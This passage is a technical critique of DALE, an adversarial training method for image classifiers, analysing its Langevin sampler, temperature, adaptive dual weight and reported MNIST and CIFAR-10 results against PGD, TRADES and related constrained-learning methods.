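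Langevin Monte Carlo needs only the gradient of the log-density. The logarithm turns the denominator into a constant, which has no gradient:

$$\nabla_\delta \log \lambda(\delta|x,y) = \nabla_\delta \log \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) = \frac{\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)}{\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)}.$$

Backpropagation computes the right-hand side, just as it computes the gradient for PGD. The sampler takes a small step along this gradient, adds fresh random noise, and repeats:

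$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta \log \ell + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and $T$ is the temperature. The gradient term carries perturbations uphill, and the noise spreads them out again. For small steps, the two flows of probability cancel when $\lambda\nabla\log\ell = T\,\nabla\lambda$, and solving this for $\lambda$ gives

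$$\lambda(\delta|x,y) \propto \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the over-smoothed density, with cutoff $\mu = 0$.

A positive cutoff $\mu$ would interfere with sampling. The density is zero where the loss is below $\mu$, so a chain that starts there has no gradient to follow. The density is still continuous whenever the loss is, although Robey and colleagues give discontinuity as their reason for avoiding the cutoff.

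### Gaussian and Laplace momentum

Robey and colleagues derive their sampler from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which borrows the equations of motion of a mechanical system. Picture $\delta$ as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $-\log\ell$, so that damaging perturbations lie in the valleys. Give the particle a momentum $p$ with as many components as $\delta$, and a kinetic energy $K(p)$. Its total energy and its motion are

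$$H(\delta,p) = -\log\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) + K(p), \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} = \nabla_p K, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \nabla_\delta\log\ell.$$

This motion keeps $H$ constant and preserves volume in the combined space of positions and momenta. It therefore leaves the joint density proportional to $e^{-H/T}$ unchanged. That density is a product of $\ell^{1/T}$ and $e^{-K/T}$, so the positions follow the target density and the momenta are independent of them. One can repeatedly redraw the momentum at random and let the particle move without changing the distribution of positions.

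A computer simulates the motion in finite steps. With step length $s$, the usual scheme, leapfrog, advances the momentum by half a step, then the position by a full step, then the momentum by another half step. Langevin Monte Carlo redraws the momentum after every leapfrog step, which makes the second momentum update irrelevant.

With the ordinary kinetic energy $K(p) = \tfrac12\|p\|_2^2$, the velocity equals the momentum, and each component of the momentum is Gaussian with variance $T$. One step moves the position to

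$$\delta + s\Big(\sqrt{T}\,\xi + \tfrac{s}{2}\nabla_\delta\log\ell\Big) = \delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta\log\ell + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi, \qquad \eta = \tfrac{s^2}{2},$$

which is the Langevin update again.

DALE uses $K(p) = \|p\|_1$ instead, the sum of the absolute values. The momentum then follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The velocity of each pixel is the sign of its momentum, so all pixels move at the same speed. The same leapfrog step gives

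$$\delta + s\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(T\xi + \tfrac{s}{2}\nabla_\delta\log\ell\Big) = \delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell + \tfrac{2T}{\eta}\,\xi\Big), \qquad \eta = s,$$

where $\xi$ now has independent Laplace components of scale 1. The noise ends up inside the sign function, as it does in the published update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big].$$

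The update has the same form as the leapfrog step but a different noise coefficient. Robey and colleagues kept $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ from the Gaussian update, whereas the derivation with Laplace momentum gives $2T/\eta$. (Their appendix also counts $T$ twice in the Gaussian noise and, taken literally, moves the perturbation towards lower loss.) At $T = 1$ and $\eta = 2/255$, the published coefficient is 0.125 and the leapfrog coefficient is 255. Even at a nominal temperature of 1, the published update would therefore produce a far more concentrated distribution than the density proportional to the loss.

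In the Gaussian version, the projection $\Pi_\Delta$ concentrates some probability on the boundary of the perturbation set. This effect disappears as the step size shrinks, but it would be severe at the step size of PGD. With $T = 1$, $\eta = 2/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the noise alone would push about 80% of the pixels to the boundary in the first step.

In the sign version, every pixel moves by exactly $\eta$ at each step. The published algorithm starts at $\delta = 0$, so with the same $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ a pixel can only take the nine values $-8/255, -6/255, \dots, 8/255$. The algorithm therefore draws perturbations from a distribution over finitely many points, although the 2021 paper emphasizes non-atomic distributions.

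### What the temperature does

For the loss $1-\delta^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the average loss under the density proportional to $\ell^{1/T}$ is $(2+2T)/(2+3T)$. In $d$ dimensions, with the loss $1-\|\delta\|^2$ on the unit ball, it is

$$\frac{1+T}{1+T+dT/2}.$$

| Temperature $T$ | Average loss, $d = 1$ | Average loss, $d = 3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.0071 |
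| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.062 |
| $3.4\times10^{-5}$ | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| $6.4\times10^{-7}$ | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as raising the cutoff $\mu$, but it leaves the density positive everywhere, so the chain always has a gradient to follow. The resulting densities maximize the average of $\log\ell$ plus $T$ times the entropy, which, like the squared norm, measures how widely a distribution spreads. Except at $T = 1$, they are generally not optimal under a cap on the squared norm.

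The last column shows how low the temperature $T$ must be for images. $T$ has to fall roughly in proportion to $1/d$ to hold the average loss at a given level.

At $T = 0$ the update has no noise. The gradient of $\log\ell$ is the gradient of $\ell$ divided by a positive number, so its signs are the same and the update is exactly the PGD step. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from $\delta = 0$ is FGSM. Robey and colleagues therefore describe both attacks as limiting cases of DALE, when the sampler and the training both use cross-entropy. It also follows that DALE at a low enough temperature is practically the same as PGD. Robey makes a similar point in his thesis, where he writes that each Langevin iteration "effectively amounts to a step of projected gradient ascent with noise".

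In the CIFAR-10 experiments, DALE searches for perturbations using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, instead of the cross-entropy. This divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions. TRADES also uses it to search for perturbations, so at zero temperature DALE's search becomes that of TRADES. When $\delta = 0$, the two predictions coincide, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and the gradient of its logarithm is zero divided by zero. An implementation therefore has to start from a small nonzero $\delta$ or treat the first step separately.

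### How much noise the experiments used

Whether DALE samples in any meaningful sense therefore depends on $T$, which Robey and colleagues do not report directly. They report the noise coefficient $\sqrt{2\eta T}$, which was $10^{-3}$ on MNIST and $10^{-4}$ on CIFAR-10. They had tried powers of ten from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-6}$ and found that robustness began to fall above $10^{-4}$. Their settings for DALE do not include $\eta$ either, but the step sizes that they used for PGD are a reasonable guess:

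| Dataset | Step size $\eta$ | Noise coefficient | $T$, published formula | $T$, leapfrog formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | $10^{-3}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | $10^{-4}$ | $6.4\times10^{-7}$ | $3.9\times10^{-7}$ |

All four temperatures are at least 20,000 times lower than 1, the temperature of the over-smoothed density. For the example loss in 3,072 dimensions, either CIFAR-10 temperature would give an average loss above 0.999, where the worst case is 1. These low temperatures probably explain how DALE can train robust image classifiers even though exact samples from the over-smoothed density would be little better than random noise.

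Let $g$ be the size of the gradient of $\log\ell$ at some pixel and $c$ the noise coefficient. In a single step, the pixel moves against its gradient only if the noise has the opposite sign and is larger than the gradient, which happens with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-g/c}$. For $c = 10^{-4}$, this is 45% when $g = 10^{-5}$, 18% when $g = 10^{-4}$, and 0.002% when $g = 10^{-3}$. So the noise mostly determines the direction of pixels that hardly affect the loss, while the rest follow the gradient. With a larger $c$, the noise also starts to reverse steps at pixels that matter, which is probably why robustness fell.

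The one-dimensional loss $1-\delta^2$ shows how far this is from sampling. The MNIST settings are a step size of 0.1 and a noise coefficient of $10^{-3}$. At $\delta = 0$ the gradient is zero, so the noise determines the direction of the step. At $\delta = \pm 0.1$ the gradient of $\log\ell$ has size 0.2, two hundred times the noise coefficient, so the next step almost certainly returns to 0. The chain moves between the peak and its two neighbours, with an average loss of 0.995. A chain that sampled the density proportional to the loss would cover the whole interval and have an average loss of 0.8. The small spread comes from the step size, since PGD without noise, started at 0.05, would also alternate between 0.05 and $-0.05$.

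Robey and colleagues offer some visual evidence that DALE's perturbations are distributed differently. They took the perturbations from the last iteration of training on MNIST and projected them onto the first two principal components of the images, the directions in which the images vary most. Compared with DALE's perturbations, those of PGD and FGSM varied more along the second component than along the first. They conclude that DALE concentrates on the direction in which the data vary most and so finds stronger perturbations.

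This is weak evidence of sampling. The plot pools perturbations of many images, so even a deterministic attack would produce a cloud of points. Each image has its own perturbation distribution, and testing it would require drawing many perturbations of that image and comparing their losses with the intended density. Robey and colleagues report no such test. DALE also searched with a different loss from PGD, and each method presumably attacked the network it was training, so either of these could explain the difference.

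The paper also reports no run without noise, which would show directly what the noise contributes. The lowest noise coefficient tested, $10^{-6}$, is close to such a run, and the paper mentions no loss of robustness at that end of the range. My best guess is that the noise contributes little or nothing.

### The missing correction and the convergence argument

A leapfrog step of finite size does not conserve energy exactly, so even a long chain converges to a slightly wrong distribution. The Metropolis–Hastings correction, which randomly accepts or rejects each move, would remove this error. DALE omits the correction, and Robey and colleagues describe this omission as typical for Langevin Monte Carlo.

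They argue that the chain still comes as close as desired to the target if the density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave. The gradient that trains the network would then have an arbitrarily small bias. If the loss is also convex in $\theta$, as in logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent converges almost surely to a neighbourhood of the optimum. For losses not convex in $\theta$, they acknowledge that the theory is less complete and rely on the good empirical record of gradient descent in large networks.

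The paper's example of log-concavity is the softmax output of a convolutional network, the vector of class probabilities. But log-concavity does not hold in the perturbation of the input, which is the variable that matters here. A log-concave density cannot have two separate peaks, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many distant local maxima of the loss around each image.

Even linear classifiers can fail the condition when there are three classes, although their cross-entropy is log-concave in $\delta$ when there are two. Suppose the two wrong classes have scores of $\delta$ and $-\delta$ relative to the correct one. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{\delta} + e^{-\delta})$, which is lowest at $\delta = 0$ and rises in both directions, so the density has a peak at each end of the interval.

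The argument also holds only for long chains with small steps. DALE restarts the chain for every batch and takes ten steps on CIFAR-10. At PGD's step size, four steps are enough to go from the centre of the perturbation set to its edge.

*Some aspects of robustness in modern Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) lists strong log-concavity and a Lipschitz-continuous gradient of the log-density as the usual assumptions behind convergence results, and describes them as rather strong. It also surveys newer samplers for densities that are rough or have unusual tails. Robey leaves faster samplers and better approximations of $\mu$ and $\gamma$ to future work. But a more accurate sampler would not by itself improve training, since at $T = 1$ it would only bring the perturbations closer to plain noise.

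*Semi-Infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, from 2025, keeps the infinitely many constraints and introduces a primal-dual algorithm for such problems, with adversarial robustness as one motivation. Its convergence proof relies on a Łojasiewicz inequality for the squared constraint violation, which means roughly that the gradient of the violation cannot be tiny while the violation is large. This condition on the constraints would have to be checked for neural networks, just as log-concavity would.

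### Other ways between the average and the worst case

Temperature is one of several dials between random noise and the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), propose a sliding scale between the two as an additional measure of robustness. The scale is the $q$-norm of the loss under a fixed distribution of perturbations, such as the uniform one:

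$$\|\ell\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. Its gradient in $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\|\ell\|_q = \|\ell\|_q^{\,1-q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell^{\,q-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big],$$

which, for the uniform distribution, is a positive multiple of the average of $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ under the density proportional to $\ell^{q-1}$. An exact Langevin sampler at temperature $T = 1/(q-1)$ draws from that density. For each image, then, training at temperature $T$ follows the gradient of a $q$-norm with $q = 1 + 1/T$. The over-smoothed density corresponds to $q = 2$. The CIFAR-10 setting, by the published formula, corresponds to a $q$ of about 1.6 million.

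In their 2022 paper on probabilistic robustness, Robey and colleagues object that the $q$-norm is too hard to evaluate during training. Sampling avoids part of this difficulty, since the direction of the gradient for each image requires only samples and not the norm itself. They also discuss the soft maximum,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[e^{t\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)}\big],$$

which likewise runs from the average to the maximum as $t$ increases from zero. Its gradient is an average under the density proportional to $e^{t\ell}$, so a Langevin sampler for it would follow the gradient of $\ell$ rather than of $\log\ell$. In practice, they report, the gradient becomes unstable for large $t$. Their last objection is that neither $q$ nor $t$ has a clear relationship to the robustness of the trained network, which makes both hard to choose. The same is true of $T$.

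Sampling the loss-proportional density is much more realistic when a perturbation consists of only a few numbers. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, apply it to transformations of images such as rotations and translations. They include the Metropolis–Hastings correction and dispense with gradients. At each step, their sampler draws a new transformation uniformly at random, whatever the current one is, and accepts it with probability

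$$\min\Big(1,\; \frac{\ell_{\text{new}}}{\ell_{\text{current}}}\Big).$$

A proposal with loss 0.3 replaces a current transformation with loss 0.9 a third of the time, and a proposal with a higher loss always replaces the current one. The normalizing constant cancels in the ratio. Each proposal requires one evaluation of the network, and the transformations need not be differentiable. A computer can evaluate the proposals in parallel because none depends on the one before.

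Hounie and colleagues found that a few steps were enough, and a standard bound shows when to expect this. After $n$ steps, the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the chain and the target assign to any event, is at most

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\text{average loss}}{\text{largest loss}}\Big)^n,$$

where the average is over uniformly random transformations. For the loss $1-\delta^2$, the ratio is 2/3, and three steps bring the distance below 4%. If the average loss is only a hundredth of the largest, the bound requires about 230 steps to reach 10%. Uniform proposals therefore work well when damaging transformations are common, and badly when they are as rare as adversarial perturbations are among random pixel changes.

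Hounie and colleagues warn of slow convergence in high dimensions. They consider accurate sampling unimportant for their purpose, because they want only approximate invariance and uniformly random augmentation already gives good results. Their method reached the state of the art at the time on automatic augmentation benchmarks for the CIFAR datasets. But those benchmarks measure accuracy on ordinary test images, and rotations are a much weaker adversary than the pixel perturbations DALE has to find.

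## Clean accuracy as a constraint with an adaptive weight

### The constrained problem

Sampling perturbations helps only with the search for damaging inputs. To protect clean accuracy, Robey and colleagues put a limit $\rho$ on the average clean loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \le \rho.$$

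A lower $\rho$ leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so the best robust loss stays the same or rises.

The limit applies to the loss, which is only loosely tied to accuracy. When a classifier gets an image wrong, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy on that image is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The error rate is therefore at most $\rho/0.69$, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 85.6% for $\rho = 0.1$. For $\rho = 0.8$, a typical setting in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the bound guarantees nothing, although the networks trained with that limit classify about 84 or 85% of clean test images correctly.

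The Lagrangian has one multiplier $\nu \ge 0$ for the limit:

$$L(\theta,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big] + \nu\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\rho\Big).$$

Minimizing $L$ over $\theta$ with $\nu$ fixed is the penalty method again. The dual problem also maximizes this minimum over $\nu$, which is easy because the minimum is a concave function of $\nu$. However complicated the networks are, $L$ is a straight line in $\nu$ for each one, and a minimum of straight lines is concave. The slope of this function at $\nu$ is the constraint violation of the network that minimizes $L$ there, provided that only one network does.

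Dual ascent maximizes this function by repeatedly minimizing the Lagrangian for the current $\nu$, measuring the violation, and adding the violation times a step size to $\nu$. In the earlier example of minimizing $x^2$ subject to $x \ge 1$, the minimizer is $x = \nu/2$ and the violation is $1-\nu/2$. Starting from $\nu = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first four values of $\nu$ are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which approach the correct value of 2. The corresponding values of $x$ are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which approach 1.

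### DALE's training loop

For a neural network, a full minimization after every change of $\nu$ would mean training to completion each time. DALE alternates small steps instead. It starts with $\nu = 0$ and repeats the following:

1. For each image in a batch, start at $\delta = 0$ and take a fixed number of Langevin steps.
2. Hold those perturbations fixed and take one gradient step in $\theta$ on the batch average of $\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) + \nu\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.
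3. After a pass through all the batches, compute the average clean loss on the $N$ training examples and update the multiplier:

$$\nu \leftarrow \Big[\nu + \eta_d\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n) - \rho\Big)\Big]_+.$$

Suppose $\nu = 0.2$, the clean loss is 1.8, the limit is $\rho = 0.8$ and the dual step size is $\eta_d = 0.001$. The violation is 1.0, so $\nu$ rises to 0.201 and the next gradient steps put slightly more weight on clean images. If the clean loss later drops to 0.6, the violation is $-0.2$ and each update lowers $\nu$ by 0.0002.

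The weight $\nu$ rises while the clean loss is above the limit $\rho$ and peaks when the loss crosses it. By then the weight is usually larger than necessary, so the clean loss keeps falling below $\rho$ until $\nu$ has come down. Training can settle only where the clean loss equals $\rho$, or at $\nu = 0$ if the limit makes no difference. Robey and colleagues observed this rise and fall when they trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The network violated the constraint at first and met it after several epochs (passes through the training data). From then on, $\nu$ fell, which shifted training towards robustness.

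The published step size is too small to fit this account if the algorithm updates $\nu$ only once per epoch, because ten epochs with a violation of 1.0 would raise $\nu$ from zero to just 0.01. The experiments probably updated $\nu$ after every batch. The reported run times imply about 385 batches per epoch, so a violation of 1.0 would raise $\nu$ by almost 0.4 in one epoch, which is enough to affect training.

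The choice of losses on CIFAR-10 also makes the early rise in $\nu$ necessary. DALE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence both to search for perturbations and as the robust loss in training. This divergence ignores the labels, which enter only through the clean loss. At $\nu = 0$, a network that gave the same output for every image would therefore achieve the lowest possible training loss.

With these losses, DALE is very close to TRADES. The TRADES objective is the clean loss plus $w$ times a measure of instability. Dividing it by $w$ gives the instability plus $1/w$ times the clean loss, so the multiplier $\nu$ corresponds to $1/w$. Since the Langevin noise is so small, the main difference between the two methods on CIFAR-10 is that DALE adjusts the weight during training.

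### Limiting the adversarial loss instead

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, exchange the two losses. They minimize the clean loss subject to a limit $r$ on the adversarial loss, which is the average loss on images that an attack such as PGD has perturbed:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big] \le r.$$

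The multiplier now weights the adversarial loss. If both problems use the same perturbations, the clean loss plus 4 times the adversarial loss has the same minimizers as the adversarial loss plus 1/4 of the clean loss. The problems differ in which loss the user can limit. A limit on the clean loss is easier to check because the user can compute that loss exactly on the training images. An attack gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, so a network may satisfy the limit $r$ against a weak attack and violate it against a stronger one.

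Chamon and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, also with a ResNet-18. The ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 85.4%, but PGD with perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel (about 2.5/255) reduced its accuracy to below 15%. They trained the constrained networks with a five-step PGD attack and tested them with a much stronger one, using fifty steps and taking the worst result of ten restarts. The constrained networks were far more robust than the ordinary one and had better clean accuracy than networks from plain adversarial training.

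These networks took 2 to 5 times as many epochs as adversarial training, depending on how hard the limit was to meet. Although Chamon and colleagues stated the requirement as a constraint, they still had to search for a good setting. They chose the limits, 0.1 and 0.4, by trial and error to get the levels of adversarial accuracy they wanted.

In the run with perturbations up to 0.01 and a limit of 0.1, the weight on the adversarial loss rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. Chamon and colleagues conclude that the adversary has almost no influence by the end. That is fair if the weight is near 0, but at 0.5 the adversarial loss still has a third of the total weight. The weight must also have changed faster than their reported settings would allow. They report one update per epoch with the Adam optimizer and a step size of at most $10^{-3}$. Adam typically changes a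 parameter by about its step size per update, so the weight would take about 200,000 epochs to reach 200.

The rise and fall suggested to them that the constraint steers the network towards a good region early in training, after which the network needs little help. To check, they trained the constrained network further on the clean loss alone. The result was less robust than the constrained network but more robust than one trained on the clean loss from a random start. They infer that some minima of the clean loss are more robust than others and that ordinary training has trouble finding the more robust ones. This inference depends on the second round of training having converged, because a network that has not yet moved far can keep some of its earlier robustness.

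If they are right, an adaptive weight both finds a good value and produces a schedule, with heavy adversarial training first and lighter training later, and a network trained at the final weight throughout might turn out worse. The experiment does not include such a network for comparison.

### What happens when the weight is fixed

Robey and colleagues did run DALE without the update of $\nu$, at ten fixed weights from 0.1 to 1.0. The table sets some of these runs beside adaptive ones, all with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

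| Weight on the clean loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD²⁰ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $\nu = 0.1$ | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed, $\nu = 0.2$ | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| Fixed, $\nu = 0.5$ | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Fixed, $\nu = 1.0$ | 84.5 | 45.8 |
| Adaptive, $\rho = 0.4$ | 86.4 | 44.3 |
| Adaptive, $\rho = 0.5$ | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Adaptive, $\rho = 0.6$ | 85.6 | 49.0 |
| Adaptive, $\rho = 0.7$ | 85.3 | 50.3 |
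| Adaptive, $\rho = 1.1$ | 82.1 | 51.7 |

Robey et al. conclude that DALE's robustness "relies on adaptively updating the dual variable", and Robey repeats this in his thesis. The results do not support this. A fixed weight of 0.1 gives higher clean accuracy and more robustness than the adaptive runs with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.6$. Compared with the adaptive run at $\rho = 0.4$, it has the same clean accuracy and is 5.2 points more robust.

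The adaptive runs with $\rho$ of 0.7 or more are more robust than any of the fixed runs but less accurate on clean images, so their extra robustness may come from a smaller weight on the clean loss rather than from adaptation. Among the fixed runs, robustness was highest at 0.1, the smallest weight tested, so the obvious next step was to try 0.05 or 0.02. A more direct test would be to train a new network from the start with its weight fixed at the final $\nu$ of an adaptive run. Without either test, the two explanations can't be distinguished.

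Across the fixed-weight runs, clean accuracy falls by almost two points as the weight on the clean loss grows from 0.1 to 1.0. This is odd because, with exact minimization, a larger weight can never lead to a higher clean loss on the training set. Suppose one network minimizes $R + \nu_1 C$ and another minimizes $R + \nu_2 C$, where $R$ is the robust loss, $C$ is the clean loss and $\nu_2 > \nu_1$. If the second network had the higher $C$, it would need a lower $R$ to compensate at $\nu_2$, and it would then beat the first at $\nu_1$, where $C$ counts for less. The fall must therefore come from overfitting, incomplete optimization or chance. Chance alone could explain differences of about a point, since Robey and colleagues report a clean accuracy for $\rho = 0.8$ of 85.0% in one place and 83.8% in another.

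Most of DALE's advantage over TRADES in clean accuracy also appears without adaptation. With $w = 6$, equivalent to $\nu \approx 0.17$, TRADES reached 80.7% clean and 49.6% robust accuracy. The fixed-weight runs at $\nu = 0.1$ and $0.2$ had about six points higher clean accuracy at the same robustness, although their objective was almost the same as that of TRADES if they used DALE's usual CIFAR-10 losses. One possible cause is the overall scale of the objective, which is six times larger in TRADES and changes the effects of the learning rate and weight decay.

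The adaptive weight still allows a limit to be stated in units of loss, which a fixed weight cannot do. The limit also seems to carry over between networks. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 at eleven values of $\rho$, and the two networks' clean accuracies differed by at most 1.7 points at each value. They did not check whether a fixed weight carries over equally well.

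This convenience requires extra tuning and training time. They tried dual step sizes from 0.1 down to 0.0001 before settling on 0.001, and they trained for 200 epochs so that $\nu$ could converge before the first cut in the learning rate. The baselines did about as well with 120 epochs. They also chose all hyperparameters by robust accuracy on held-out images, so $\rho$ was more a setting to tune than an outside requirement in these experiments.

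### Constraints and penalties in deep learning

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, but accept them for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. Whether clean accuracy needs a constraint thus depends on the application. A hospital that must keep its error rate below a certain limit would need one, but a penalty is acceptable for a researcher who just wants a good balance between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

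Ramirez and colleagues' evidence on tuning is more convincing than the DALE ablation. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as dual step sizes, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the penalty run closest to the target. They concede that a finer grid might contain a suitable weight, but a wrong weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a wrong step size only slows the search for the right solution. The multiplier updates added about 5% to the running time in this task and under 2% in a second one.

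They also argue that explicit limits make teams more accountable than penalty weights do. Anyone can see when a team raises a stated limit from 0.5 to 0.8, but lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning even though it relaxes the requirement just as much.

Their other main argument, that a penalty may be unable to reach the constrained solution, also applies to DALE. They give the example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. The solution is $x = \pi/6$. But $\cos x + \nu\sin x$ is concave on this interval for every $\nu \ge 0$, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. At $x = 0$ the objective is higher than it needs to be, and at $x = \pi/2$ the constraint is violated. Plain gradient steps on $x$ and $\nu$ do not converge to the solution either, because the function stays concave in $x$ as $\nu$ changes. DALE updates its multiplier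 with plain gradient steps, so it can also miss some constrained solutions unless the trade-off between robust and clean loss is close to convex.

The classical remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty on the violation. Near the solution of the example, with $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the function to minimize is

$$\cos x + \nu(\sin x - 0.5) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(\sin x - 0.5)^2.$$

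With the correct multiplier, the first two terms have a second derivative of $-1.15$ at $x = \pi/6$, and the quadratic term adds $0.75\,\beta$. When $\beta$ is above about 1.54, the sum is positive, so the curve bends upwards there and gradient descent can settle at the solution.

Practitioners more often use PI control, a technique from engineering in which the multiplier responds to changes in the violation as well as to its size. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, write the update for a violation $g_t$ at step $t$ as

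$$\nu \leftarrow \big[\nu + \eta_d\,g_t + \omega\,(g_t - g_{t-1})\big]_+.$$

Suppose the clean loss has fallen from 1.8 to 1.6 since the last update, with $\rho = 0.8$, $\eta_d = 0.001$ and $\omega = 0.01$. DALE's update would raise $\nu$ by 0.0008. The extra term subtracts 0.002, so $\nu$ falls by 0.0012 even though the constraint is still violated. This reduces the overshoot that makes plain updates swing in and out of the permitted region. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for equality constraints the method takes exactly the same path as gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian, and that for inequalities such as DALE's the two converge to the same points. The equivalence requires a single gradient step on the network between multiplier updates. A larger $\omega$ damps the swings more but can make the optimization badly conditioned, so $\omega$ is another hyperparameter to choose.

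*AL-CoLe* (2025) compares the plain and augmented methods on classification with fairness constraints, using identical settings. The augmented method produced smoother multipliers and a final network that was slightly more accurate and closer to satisfying the constraints. Choosing at random among networks from different stages of plain training did about as well, but requires storing and deploying many networks. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) finds no standard, widely accepted way to train deep networks under constraints.

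The closest successor to DALE's constraint is LORE, a method for making image encoders robust. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) apply it mainly to CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. LORE minimizes how far an attack can move an image's embedding from the original model's embedding of the clean image. It also requires the squared distance between the new and original models' embeddings of the clean image to be at most $\rho$ times the original embedding's squared length. LORE adopts this kind of constraint from DALE but finds perturbations with PGD instead of DALE's sampler.

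Their limit ensures that the cosine similarity between an image and any caption changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.1$ the bound is 0.63, which is loose for a quantity between $-1$ and 1. In practice, raising $\rho$ increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy, as in DALE.

LORE also had a better trade-off than a fixed penalty on the same distance throughout a range of weights and limits. This is better evidence than the 2021 ablation because it compares whole curves instead of a few points. But LORE's weight varies between images as well as over time, because a small second network computes it from each image's original embedding. A single adaptive weight for all images did significantly worse, so part of the gain over the fixed penalty probably comes from varying the weight between images.

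## What the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show

### Design and main results

Robey and colleagues tested DALE on two standard image sets. On MNIST, they trained a four-layer convolutional network for 50 epochs and allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 and allowed perturbations of up to 8/255. They reran the competing methods using versions based on public code, and measured robustness with the FGSM and PGD attacks. Two of the competitors, CLP and ALP, are older methods that penalize differences between the network's outputs on pairs of images.

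| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD²⁰ (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 94.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 28 |
| FGSM | 72.6 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 53 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 288 |
| CLP | 79.8 | 53.9 | 48.4 | 341 |
| ALP | 75.9 | 55.0 | 48.8 | 341 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 55.2 | 49.6 | 422 |
| MART | 78.9 | 55.6 | 49.8 | 314 |
| DALE, $\rho = 0.5$ | 86.0 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 421 |
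| DALE, $\rho = 0.8$ | 85.0 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 423 |
| DALE, $\rho = 1.1$ | 82.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 421 |

On CIFAR-10, DALE with $\rho = 0.8$ beats PGD training by 1.2 points on clean images and 2.0 points under attack. It beats TRADES and MART by 4.3 and 6.1 points on clean images, but its leads of 0.5 and 0.3 points under attack are too small to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, not counting variation between training runs, and the tables list one number per setting without error bars.

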